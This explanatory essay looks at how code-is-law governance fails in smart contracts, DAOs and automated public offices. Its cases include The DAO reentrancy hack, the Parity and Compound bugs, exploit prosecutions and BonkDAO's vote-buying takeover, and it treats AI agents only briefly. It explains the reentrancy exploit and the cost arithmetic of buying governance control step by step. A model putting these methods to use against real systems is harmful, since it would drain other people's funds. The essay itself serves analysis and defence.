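# Failures of code-is-law governance and lessons for AI agents running institutions

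## What does "code is law" mean, and what was it meant to fix?

"Code is law" is the idea that the software's behavior determines what is allowed, and no higher authority can correct it. In an institution run this way, no clerk, judge or manager can reverse a payment or any other outcome the program produces. The phrase comes from arguments about the early internet. Programmers who build blockchains (ledgers shared across many computers so that no single owner can alter them) later adopted it as a goal. Public offices moved in a similar direction without using the phrase, as computers took over decisions about grants, fines and taxes that officials used to make one at a time.

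### How a warning became a recommendation

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig made the phrase "code is law" famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. Lessig counted four forces that limit what people do: law, social norms, markets and "architecture", his word for features of the world that make some acts easy and others impossible. For example, an armrest in the middle of a bench stops people from sleeping on it, even when no police officer is there. On the internet, the architecture is software, so the people who write it regulate everyone who uses it.

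A website that admits only adults could check visitors' ages with a digital certificate that shows only their age, or with one that also reveals their name, address and citizenship. Both designs keep children out, but only the first protects privacy, and programmers choose between them in response to whatever the market rewards. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), a short essay for general readers, Lessig wrote that code is a regulator that "threatens liberty" and that citizens should question the design of software as they question the acts of Congress. He did not think that keeping government away would help, because private interests would then do the regulating. In his 1999 column *The Code Is the Law*, he had taken it as given that software regulates and asked only whether it does so openly and which values it serves. The slogan originally described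 the problem that unelected programmers already had the last word in many places.

Software can also block an act before it happens, whereas courts enforce a statute after someone has broken it, as *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (De Filippi and Hassan, 2018) points out. A person who breaks a statute therefore gets to act first and can defend the act in court later. The paper's main example is copy protection. Copyright law allows some copying, such as for teaching or parody, but copy-protection software rarely distinguishes between uses and tends to block them all.

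Blockchain developers saw an opportunity in the same facts. If a program can bind everyone in advance, and nobody can tamper with it, then people who trust neither each other nor the courts can still make deals. The slogan became a formal principle in 2016, after The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, lost a large part of its money and most of the network agreed to undo the loss. A minority refused and kept the original ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. In a declaration published that August, Ethereum Classic (2016) lists "code is law" among its principles and forbids anyone to reverse a transaction "for any reason".

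In Ethereum Classic's *Code is Law*, a longer statement of the principle, supporters call contract code the "ultimate arbiter" of what happens on the chain and rule out refunds "unless pre-programmed". They accept that the police may pursue a thief and that stolen money may go back to its owner, but they oppose rewriting the ledger to return it. Whether a victim recovers the money therefore probably depends on whether anyone can find the thief.

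### What a DAO is made of

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term in the 1990s, and his *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (1997) describes the vending machine as a primitive ancestor because it takes a coin and dispenses a drink without a cashier. A blockchain lets the parties share one copy of the program. *Towards Enhanced Oversight of "Self-Governing" Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Minn, 2019) explains that before blockchains, each party would have had to run its own version and hope that the two matched.

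*DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014), by Ethereum's inventor Vitalik Buterin, describes a contract in which a customer locks up 500 dollars to pay for a website. The program releases the money to the builder if the customer agrees that the site is finished, and returns it to the customer if the builder gives up. If the two disagree, a judge decides after a seven-day wait. Even in one of the field's founding texts, a person decides whether the builder did the job, because the program cannot.

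A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is an organization in which smart contracts and members' votes control the money and the rules. Buterin summed it up as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". A few more terms describe how the humans take part:

- A governance token is a tradable token that gives its holder votes in a DAO, usually one vote per token. DuPont, in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, describes how this worked in The DAO: people who put in more money got more votes, and they could in principle vote on something as small as hiring one employee. It is closer to owning shares than to being a citizen.
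- A quorum is the minimum number of votes needed for a proposal to count. In a DAO with one million tokens and a quorum of 10 percent, a proposal fails unless holders cast at least 100,000 votes. If exactly that many vote, and a simple majority decides, 50,001 votes are enough to move the money.
- A timelock is a compulsory delay between the approval of a decision and its execution. It gives members time to spot a mistake, or to take their money out before a decision they dislike takes effect.

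The design was meant to solve a problem in ordinary companies, where owners depend on managers who know more than they do and may put their own interests first. Company law handles this with duties, audits and lawsuits, all of which cost money. Minn describes DAOs as an attempt to remove the problem by removing the manager, and smart contracts more generally as a way to save on courts, arbitration and middlemen. But automation also takes human discretion out of the execution, which guarantees that a contract runs "for better or worse", in the words of *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*.

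### From the clerk to the computer

Public offices had a different problem, the discretion of their clerks. In the Netherlands, officials who awarded student grants once had enormous freedom. They knew many applicants personally, phoned to ask how their studies were going, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. They also gave women less than men, reasoning that a girl could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) tell these stories in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, the standard account of how such offices later changed.

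Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store files and print letters. By the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided; a person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, because the officials who met the public made the decisions. In a screen-level bureaucracy officials work through the computer, and in a system-level bureaucracy no official handles ordinary cases. A system-level bureaucracy relies on an automated decision system, which is software that decides, or in effect decides, a person's entitlement, debt or penalty.

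Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge had the final say. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to have a chance of a reduction, but under the new system the law no longer allowed one.

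*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit cases, and that they came to settle about 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns filed each year.

Automating these decisions is appealing because a car or a sewing kit cannot count against applicants if the program never sees it. Two students with the same facts get the same grant, and both can work out the amount beforehand. Once the system exists, deciding another case costs almost nothing, and there is no official to bribe. Ethereum Classic's supporters promise much the same when they contrast corruptible institutions with the "cold hard logic" of contract code.

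Some of this came true. Zouridis and colleagues criticize the change but grant that large agencies became faster and in many respects more equitable. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. If that holds more widely, a partly automated office could be worse than either a fully human or a fully automated one.

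The discretion remained, though, because somebody has to turn a statute into a program and choose a definition for every vague term. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this made system designers policy makers, just as the clerks had been. Dutch politicians approved the budgets and the rule changes but never openly debated whether they wanted the transformation.

### Rules, standards and unsettled words

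Lawyers have long distinguished rules from standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance, such as a speed limit of 80 kilometres an hour. A standard sets a goal, such as driving with reasonable care, and someone judges afterwards whether it was met. Rules are easy to apply and their results are easy to predict, but they give bad answers in unusual cases. Standards handle those cases better but depend on a judge, who may be slow, prejudiced or corrupt.

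Computers have traditionally been better suited to rules. Bovens and Zouridis note that law with an if/then structure is easy to program, while law that only lists the interests to weigh is not. De Filippi and Hassan expect that legislators will also come to draft law as programmers write code, so that it is easier to automate.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that even a rule is not completely fixed, because general words have clear cases and also borderline cases on which competent speakers disagree. Better drafting can reduce the number of borderline cases but not eliminate them, since nobody can foresee every combination of facts.

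Suppose a statute gives a higher grant to students who "live away from their parents". A student who rents a room in another city clearly qualifies. An official would have to think about one who rents the flat above the parents' shop, or who sleeps at home three nights a week. A conventional program needs a sharper test, so the programmer writes one that pays the higher grant if the student's registered address differs from the parents'. This test gives an answer for every student, so the programmer has decided all the unclear cases at once, without meeting any of the students and perhaps without realising there was anything to decide.

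The designers of the Dutch grant system built one reading of the travel expense rules into the software, and an administrative court rejected that reading. Such a mistake is worse in software than when a clerk makes it, because it affects everyone, not just one clerk's applicants. This is how Australia's Robodebt scheme could bill welfare recipients across the country for debts they did not owe.

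### Three kinds of machine decision-maker

The grant program follows fixed rules written by a programmer, so the same facts always produce the same result. Smart contracts work this way too. Anyone with access to the code can in principle find the reason for a decision, but in practice this can be hopeless. Zouridis and colleagues found the decision rules in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts, after years of additions to old software.

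A classifier is a trained model that sorts cases into categories, such as permitted and forbidden posts. Engineers train it on many examples, often ones that people have already labelled, until its output mostly matches the labels, rather than writing its rules themselves. It typically gives each new post a score, and the operator chooses the score above which a post is removed. A classifier can score any post, including one that nobody foresaw. When the score is wrong, however, the operator can't point to a line of code that caused the error, and often can't give the post's author a reason.

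An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that works on a task over many steps and can act through software tools. It might read an application, check a register, write to the applicant and order the payment. Its operators instruct it in ordinary language, so they can give it standards as well as rules.

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider writes that he long wanted online communities to rest on deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Its rigidity lets people trust it to follow its rules and not somebody's whims. But clear rules also invite people to violate their spirit, and few communities adopted the systems he and his collaborators proposed. He now thinks, reluctantly, that an agent working from a plain-language constitution may be a more practical foundation, although its output can vary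 even when the prompt stays the same. An office could also combine a classifier to choose which files to check, fixed rules to compute the amounts and an agent to handle the letters.

### Three ways to fail

Rigidity means applying a rule as written to a case its makers did not foresee or would have decided differently. A student who has fled a violent home and sleeps on friends' sofas has no new address to register, so the program pays the lower grant.

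Exploitability is how easily someone can use a system's rules or inputs to get a result its makers did not intend. For example, if a program pays a higher grant to students who live away from home, a student who lives at home can collect it by registering at a cousin's address, even with the program running exactly as written.

Recourse is a usable way for an affected person to learn of a decision, contest it and have it reversed. If any of these steps fails in practice, the person has no recourse. For example, a right of appeal does little for the student on the sofa if the letter announcing the decision goes to their parents' house.

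## What happens when a smart contract does something nobody intended?

A smart contract carries out its code whether or not anyone wanted the result. Anyone who wants a different result has to act from outside the program, and whether they can depends on who controls the software around it. Three Ethereum projects faced this problem between 2016 and 2021, with outcomes ranging from a refund to a permanent loss. American courts have since had to decide whether taking money that a program releases is a crime.

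### The DAO

In March 2016 Christoph Jentzsch of Slock.it, a small blockchain company, published the design of The DAO, an investment fund written in about 900 lines of code. Investors would exchange ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens and vote on which ventures to fund. DuPont recounts that the most popular proposal was Slock.it's own, for a smart lock for people who rent out their homes. Some investors worried that the company had built the fund mainly to finance itself.

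The sale ran from 30 April to 28 May. An estimated 10,000 to 20,000 people paid in just under 12 million ether, about 14 percent of all ether in existence. DuPont values this at about $250 million (roughly $21 per ether) and Minn at $150 million (roughly $12.50 per ether). Either amount would have been a crowdfunding record.

Under the terms on The DAO's website, the code on the blockchain was the whole agreement. Descriptions in English, including the terms page itself, were "merely offered for educational purposes" and could not add to the code or change it. An investor who trusted those descriptions therefore had no promise to rely on if the code behaved differently.

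On 26 May three researchers warned that voters could game the fund in eight ways, and asked for a moratorium. Slock.it's chief operating officer replied that there was no need for panic. In early June programmers found a separate problem, a bug that could let someone collect the same payment over and over.

The bug mattered because of the way investors could leave. A token holder who disliked the fund's decisions could "split", which moved that person's share of the ether into a new copy of The DAO. The program handled a split in this order:

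1. It looked up how many tokens the leaver held and sent the matching ether to the new fund.
2. It paid the leaver any rewards owed.
3. It set the leaver's balance to zero.

On Ethereum, a departing member can be a program, and a payment to a program can make it run. The attacker wrote one that requested another split when it received the payment in step 2. The first request had not reached step 3, so the member's balance had not yet been reduced and The DAO sent the same share again. Programmers call this reentrancy, because the second request enters the function before the first has left it.

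Suppose The DAO holds 1,000 ether and the attacker's tokens are worth 100:

| Event | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in The DAO | Ether in the attacker's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| First request | 100 | 900 | 100 |
| Second request, made during the first | 100 | 800 | 200 |
| Third request, made during the second | 100 | 700 | 300 |
| Requests stop and The DAO updates its records | 0 | 700 | 300 |

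If the program had set the balance to zero before sending anything, the second request would have paid out nothing. Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities*, a security auditor's guide to DAO failures, gives this reordering as a standard fix and says that most developers now know the risk.

On 17 June 2016 an unknown person used the flaw to take nearly 3.7 million ether, almost a third of the fund. The ether was worth between $46 million and $77 million at the two prices above.

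The attacker could not spend the ether yet, because it had gone into a copy of The DAO whose rules locked it for 28 days. Exchanges closed off the ways to cash out, and a group of programmers used the same flaw to move much of the remaining ether to safety. Someone claiming to be the attacker announced that they had obtained the money legitimately, which was not an absurd position given The DAO's terms, and threatened legal action against anyone who tried to take it back.

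### The fork and the people who refused it

Ethereum's developers first proposed an update that would have blocked any transaction moving the stolen ether, but they dropped it for technical reasons. They then proposed a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that makes the old software incompatible with the new. The new software would move the ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw their money.

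In an online poll that weighted votes by ether held, about 87 percent of the vote favored the fork. The votes represented only about 5.5 percent of all ether, and the result was not binding. The decision lay with the miners, whose computers added new transactions to the ledger, and with everyone else who ran Ethereum's software. Most of them installed the new version, and the fork took effect on 20 July 2016.

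The minority that stayed on the old ledger, Ethereum Classic, had a serious case. Investors had accepted terms that put the code first, and some now wanted an exception because the code had cost them money. If a majority could move this ether, any balance was safe only until a large enough group wanted it moved, and a government might ask for the next transfer. The people urging the fork were also not neutral. Buterin, for example, had lent his name to The DAO as one of its 12 "curators". Some opponents of the fork even called the attacker the rightful owner of the ether.

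Reversals have not become routine on Ethereum, despite fears that they would. Dotcom reports strong resistance to any further fork there since 2016, however large the theft. The separate Gnosis Chain did fork to recover $9 million, according to a notice carried in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. But the restraint on Ethereum strengthens the complaint about favoritism, because the DAO's investors got a remedy that the community has refused to people who lost more.

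### Parity and Compound

Users of the Parity wallet were among those who lost more. Parity Technologies, co-founded by one of Ethereum's creators, offered a wallet that released money only when several owners approved. To keep each wallet small and cheap, Parity put most of the program in one shared contract, called a library, which every wallet needed in order to do anything. Nobody had claimed ownership of the library. On 6 November 2017, a user known as devops199 called the function that assigns an owner, became the library's owner, and then called the function that deletes it. The user later wrote that it was an accident.

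The deletion froze 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, then worth about $150 million. Nobody stole anything, and the ledger still showed the ether in its owners' wallets, but every withdrawal depended on code that no longer existed. About 60 percent of the ether belonged to Polkadot, a project led by Parity's co-founder. Neither the owners nor Parity could recover it without a change to Ethereum itself. In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed a change that would have restored the missing code. In another poll weighted by holdings, 55 percent voted against it and 39 percent in favor. Ethereum never adopted the change, and the ether stayed locked.

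Compound's mistake instead let money flow out, and the people in charge could not stop it. Compound is a lending service on Ethereum whose users earn its governance token, COMP, as a reward. The token holders' latest upgrade to the reward program took effect at the end of September 2021. Compound Labs, the company behind the service, had reviewed the code.

The program calculated a user's reward from the gap between two counters, one for the market and one for the user. The upgrade changed the market counter's starting value from zero to 10^36, and new users were supposed to start from the same number. But the program gave them that number only if the market's counter was greater than the starting value, when it should have tested for "greater than or equal to". In some markets the two were equal, so new users there started from zero and the program treated the whole gap as rewards they had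 earned.

Any change to Compound needed a proposal, a vote and a timelock delay, which took about seven days in all. Compound had no switch to stop the rewards in the meantime. Users claimed about $70 million in COMP, by Dotcom's count. Then somebody noticed that anyone could call a function named "drip", which refilled the faulty contract from a reserve, and the total released rose to about $147 million. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, resorted to asking people on Twitter to return the money. He offered to let them keep 10 percent and said that otherwise it would be reported to the tax authorities as income.

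Compulsory delays strongly affected the outcome in both The DAO and Compound. The DAO's 28-day lock kept the attacker from withdrawing the money while people argued about what to do. In Compound, a timelock delayed the repair while money was still leaving the system. A timelock on changes protects members from bad proposals, including those passed with purchased votes, but it also delays urgent fixes. Dotcom therefore suggests a separate, faster route that can only pause the system.

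### Why no program covers every case

The theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s for paper contracts, gives a general explanation of what went wrong. It starts from the observation that two parties cannot write down what should happen in every possible future. They will not think of some situations, and others are too unlikely to be worth the cost of drafting. Both parties can also see some facts that no outsider could check, such as whether a website is any good.

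The contract therefore has gaps, and the important question is who decides what happens when one comes up. Grossman and Hart called this power residual control, meaning the right to decide everything the contract does not settle. On their account, owning something mostly means having this right. Someone who leases a machine may use it in the ways the lease lists, and the owner decides on all other uses.

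Programs are finite too, so the argument also applies to them. When a paper contract doesn't cover a case, the parties notice and start talking. But a smart contract, like the student grant program, usually produces some result even in a case nobody foresaw, so nothing alerts the parties to the gap. Nobody at The DAO decided that a member could withdraw the same share thirty times, but the program had no step that prevented it.

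Residual control existed in all three cases, but mostly not where the designers had put it. The DAO's curators controlled which proposals could receive money, and Minn describes their power within the fund as unfettered. That power could not stop the attacker, who never made a proposal. Only the miners and software operators could act, and no investor had appointed them. They were also the only ones who could act in the Parity wallet case, and they declined. Compound's token holders did have official authority to step in, but they needed a week to act.

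Defenders of code is law can answer that the parties are free to make a contract complete by agreeing that whatever the code does is final. This is consistent, and it is appealing because anyone trusted to fill the gaps could abuse that power, and smart contracts were built to avoid relying on such people. But the agreement lets the first person to find a gap decide how to use it, and that person has usually been looking for one. In 2016, the agreement held only until the loss reached a large share of all the ether in existence.

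Better testing helps with bugs like Compound's, where everyone would have agreed on the right answer beforehand. Programmers can also prove mathematically that code matches a specification. But somebody has to write the specification, and it will have gaps for the same reasons the contract did.

The theory does not settle who should hold the power. Minn argues against giving it to a majority of members, who may favor themselves. If a faulty program overpays 60 percent of the members at the expense of the other 40 percent, the majority will probably vote to keep the fault. Minn would send such disputes to ordinary courts.

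### "The code allowed it" as a defense

Some of these disputes have reached the courts, mostly as criminal cases. The usual American charge is wire fraud, which requires prosecutors to show that the defendant misled somebody about something that mattered. But a person who exploits a smart contract may never communicate with anybody.

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg withdrew about $110 million that other users had deposited in Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. He first traded with himself to drive up the price of the platform's token, MNGO, and of contracts tied to it. The platform lent against collateral at its current market price, so someone who could briefly raise that price tenfold could borrow ten times as much. Eisenberg called what he did a "successful and legal trading strategy". According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks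 acquittal or new trial*, his lawyers argued at trial that he had broken no law because the platform allowed the trades.

In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud over his trading on Mango Markets. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors had not tied the trading closely enough to New York, where they brought the case, and had not proved a false statement. The judge vacated the two commodities convictions, which left the government to decide whether to retry those charges, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) explains. He acquitted Eisenberg outright of wire fraud.

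The judge's reasoning on wire fraud was close to a code-is-law argument. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and no user promised to repay. Eisenberg pressed a button labelled "borrow", but the judge found no evidence that pressing it created any duty. The judge also reasoned that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because the platform measured its value automatically.

Prosecutors have appealed. They argue that "borrow" means taking something you intend to return, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They compare the platform to the software a bank uses to approve loans, and point out that people could pause it and did so after Eisenberg's trades. The two sides disagree over whether a description outside the code counts, a question The DAO's terms had tried to settle in advance. The prosecutors seem right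 that it does, since people usually learn what a button does from a user guide.

No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Eisenberg is serving four years for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him.

The judge did not hold that anything a program permits is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that Eisenberg had also moved the price of MNGO on other platforms, and that the court judged those trades by their effect on the wider market, so what Mango's code allowed was irrelevant to them.

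The second acquittal came in a case where the victims were themselves exploiting the system. Some traders run "sandwich" bots, which watch for someone's pending purchase, buy just before it to push the price up, and sell straight afterwards. In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made $25 million from such bots in 12 seconds by using a bug in MEV-Boost. Most of Ethereum's validators, who replaced miners in 2022 as the operators who add transactions to the ledger, run this software. According to prosecutors, the brothers baited the bots with attractive trades, then tampered with the process to leave them holding nearly worthless tokens.

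凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), a Chinese account based on Bloomberg's reporting, lists the charges against the brothers as wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. A jury heard three weeks of evidence in 2025 but could not agree on a verdict. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, so they will not face a second trial.

A validator signs a short summary of a block of transactions before the block joins the ledger, and part of the prosecutors' case treated the brothers' signature as a false promise. Pearl (2026), in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*, quotes the judge's answer that the signature identifies which validator is proposing the block, so that Ethereum's financial incentives can work. The judge also found no misrepresentation in the trades. The trades took place outside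 any regulated market with rules against them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

Clarke said she was not ruling on whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". Neither acquittal settles whether the people who lost money can sue for it. Both come from trial judges, and other courts are free to reject their reasoning. Eisenberg's acquittal is also less secure than the brothers', because his jury convicted him and an appeal court could restore that verdict, while the brothers' jury never reached one.

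A third Manhattan case went the other way. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that in October 2026 a jury took about two hours to convict a Maryland cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over the loss of more than $53 million from Uranium Finance, another exchange run by smart contracts. The defense had begun by disputing who carried out the exploit, so the jury was not only deciding whether exploiting the code was legal. But Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* describes computer fraud as the central charge, and the lawyers argued over whether he had damaged the exchange. When prosecutors charge someone with damaging a computer system, they have less need to prove that the person lied.

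Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian mathematician, is accused of taking about $16.5 million from Indexed Finance in 2021, when he was a teenager, and about $48.8 million from KyberSwap in 2023. He has yet to stand trial. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America against Andean Medjedovic* (2024) alleges that he borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens and used them for deceptive trades that he knew would make the platforms' contracts miscalculate prices, allowing him to withdraw investors' money at those artificial prices.

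According to the law firm WeirFoulds, Medjedovic has reportedly said that he only did what Indexed Finance's smart contract allowed. No court has ruled on that argument. In late 2021 an Ontario judge issued a warrant for his arrest after he failed to take part in an investor's civil case. Fasken's *Is Code Law* (2022) recounts that the trial judge expected him to argue that code is law, but a January 2022 ruling concerned only the inspection of seized devices.

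Serbian police arrested him in 2024 at the request of the Netherlands. A Belgrade court refused to extradite him, partly because it thought the Dutch had not shown that he was the attacker, and he was released that November after 105 days. Detektor's *Canadian Crypto Fugitive Slips Dragnet in Serbia, Surfaces in Bosnia* (2026) traced him to an address near Sarajevo but did not find him, and he was still at large in January 2026.

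If he is tried in Brooklyn, the two Manhattan acquittals would only partly help him. He faces a wire fraud charge like the one that failed against Eisenberg and the brothers, but also charges of computer hacking, money laundering and attempted extortion. The extortion charge rests on messages sent after the KyberSwap attack, rather than on anything a smart contract did. In them, the attacker offered to return half of the investors' losses in exchange for complete control of the platform.

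## Can control of a DAO be bought?

Yes, in most DAOs anyone can buy votes on public exchanges, and some treasuries have held far more than it cost to win a vote over them. A buyer needs no bug like the ones in The DAO or Compound, because the program counts the votes correctly and then pays out. In July 2026, BonkDAO lost about $20 million this way to someone who had acquired about 1 percent of its tokens.

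### BonkDAO, day by day

BonkDAO manages a treasury of BONK, a dog-themed cryptocurrency on the Solana blockchain. Its members vote through Realms, a system that more than 800 DAOs use, and each BONK carries one vote. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), a security company's analysis, lists the settings relevant to the takeover. Anyone with 100 million BONK, worth about $500, could submit a binding proposal. The quorum was 1 percent of supply, or 879.95 billion BONK. A proposal that passed could move money out of the treasury without a second signature or any delay, because the timelock was set to zero seconds.

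On 30 June someone submitted proposal 76, "Sowellian BonkDAO", from an anonymous wallet. The author presented it as a reform and offered rewards to people who voted yes. It also contained an instruction to transfer 4,426,104,450,305 BONK, about 5 percent of the supply, to a wallet the author controlled. The description didn't mention the transfer, but Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymously written account of the attack, points out that anyone who read beyond the description could have found the instruction in seconds, at any time in the next six days.

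On 4 and 5 July the owner of a second wallet collected about 882 billion BONK, just over the quorum. This cost about $4.4 million, according to most reports. The tokens came partly from the exchanges Bybit and Binance and partly from loans.

Voting closed on 6 July at 09:42 UTC, with 882,383,387,283 BONK in favor and 710,848,288 against. The yes votes cleared the quorum by 0.3 percent, and nearly all of them came from one wallet. Seven wallets voted, while about 18,000 members did not. QuillAudits gives the turnout as 2.9 percent, which seems inconsistent with these numbers, since the votes were 1.0 percent of the supply and seven of 18,000 members would be 0.04 percent. Because there was no timelock, the transfer ran in the same transaction that closed the vote.

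About an hour later, the buyer started selling the tokens it had voted with. BonkDAO acknowledged the loss and notified the police about eight hours after the vote, and two exchanges suspended BONK withdrawals. These steps came too late to stop the transfer. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* reports that the attacker sent $188,000 to an exchange and moved the rest to a new shared wallet.

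Published figures for the loss range from $19.3 million (Rekt) to $21.2 million (QuillAudits), with Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) at $20.5 million. They differ because they value the same 4.4 trillion tokens at different prices, from $4.36 to $4.79 per million BONK. Warminsky's *Attackers vote themselves $20 million in BONK cryptocurrency* reports that the price was down about 7 percent by the afternoon that day. All of these figures are paper values. Anyone who tried to sell 5 percent of all BONK at once would push the price down and probably receive less than the lowest figure.

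### When an attack pays

Let C be what an attacker spends on votes, R what the tokens fetch when the attacker sells them again, and V the money the vote can move. The attack pays when

C − R < V

For BonkDAO, C was about $4.4 million and V about $20 million, so the attack would have been profitable even if the purchased tokens had become worthless as soon as the vote closed.

The tokens still had value, but the exact figure for R is unclear. The Defiant, citing the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, reports that the buyer sold $5.3 million of BONK after the vote. This is more than the usual figure for the whole purchase, but the buyer had borrowed some of the tokens and still owed them to a lender. The Defiant also puts the purchases alone at $8 million, although 882 billion BONK were worth only about $4.2 million even at the higher of the two prices above. Either the buyer acquired many more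 tokens than they voted with, or one of the figures is wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to the result, since even $8 million is far below $20 million.

The attacker's vote may fail. If its chance of success is p, the attack is worth trying when pV is greater than C − R. With BonkDAO's numbers and no resale, a 22 percent chance would have been enough. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that the buyer also risks a fall in the token's price while holding the tokens. A successful raid tends to cause such a fall. But *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trader can bet against a token first, then vote for something harmful and profit from the fall.

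QuillAudits recommends setting the quorum high enough that buying the tokens to meet it costs more than the treasury is worth. This helps, but it ignores the buyer's ability to resell the tokens. The stolen BONK was 5 percent of the supply, so at a constant price any quorum above 5 percent would have met this standard. But a buyer who could resell at 80 percent of the purchase price would lose only a fifth of the outlay, so the quorum would have to exceed 25 percent to make the attack lose money. Buying that many tokens would raise the price, which helps the DAO, but few DAOs could gather a 25 percent quorum for ordinary business.

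The gap was even wider in two other attacks in 2026. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) reports that the votes cost about $951. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes a buyer who spent $20,200 on tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode that June, and gained control of contracts holding $9.5 million. The buyer got away with only $1.8 million, because operators halted Neutron and then the Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, and moved some of the money out of the attacker's wallet during the halt. V is therefore better understood as the money an attacker can keep, which depends on whether anyone outside the DAO can and will step in.

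### Does 15 percent turnout mean that 7.65 percent wins?

If 15 percent of a DAO's tokens vote, a buyer can gain control with 51 percent of that 15 percent, or 7.65 percent of the supply, only if the tokens come from people who would otherwise have voted. People often use this calculation to argue that low turnout makes control cheap. Chainscore Labs, a blockchain consultancy, applies it to a turnout of 5 percent and gets 2.55 percent.

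Suppose a DAO has 100 million tokens and the holders of 15 million usually vote:

| Where the bought tokens come from | Tokens bought | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular voters, and the rest of them oppose the buyer | 7.65 million | 7.65 million | 7.35 million | Passes |
| Idle holders, and all regular voters oppose the buyer | 7.65 million | 7.65 million | 15 million | Fails |
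| Idle holders, and all regular voters oppose the buyer | 15.1 million | 15.1 million | 15 million | Passes |
| Idle holders, and regular voters split 6 million for, 9 million against | 3.1 million | 9.1 million | 9 million | Passes |

Buying a token from an opponent shifts the margin by two votes, because the buyer gains one and the opposition loses one. Buying from an idle holder shifts it by only one vote and raises turnout. If T is the share of the supply that would vote against the buyer, and φ is the fraction of purchased tokens that come from those opponents, the buyer needs more than T / (1 + φ) of the supply to win. When T is 15 percent, the buyer needs more than 7.5 percent of the supply if every purchased token comes from an opponent, and more than 15 percent if none does.

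The higher number is probably closer for a buyer who faces alert and united opponents. Balietti and colleagues cite research showing that exchanges hold large amounts of governance tokens and have not voted with them, so tokens bought on an exchange were mostly idle before. Neither number guarantees a win, because idle holders may vote to defend the treasury. *SoK* puts the amount that does at more than 50 percent of the circulating supply. Some DAOs count only tokens that holders have registered or delegated beforehand, so a buyer there only needs to exceed the amount already delegated.

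The BonkDAO attacker's only real obstacle was the quorum, not this arithmetic, because the votes against came to less than 0.001% of the supply.

### How few people vote

Turnout in DAO votes is usually low. In a study of 342 DAOs by Cong and others, cited by Balietti and colleagues, participation averaged about 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in traditional corporations. In Uniswap and Compound, two of the best-known DAOs, holders use less than 10 percent of the tokens in an average vote.

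The people who do vote tend to have large holdings. In the 342 DAOs, voters who each held more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal together had 76.2 percent of the voting power. In a separate study of 872 DAOs, Kitzler and others found that in 7.54 percent of them, the people who built or ran the project had enough votes, on average, to decide alone. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) looked at four platforms and found that the three or four largest holders could settle almost every vote. It also calculated what an outsider would have had to spend to change each result if nobody else changed their vote. That cost did not seem to rise over time.

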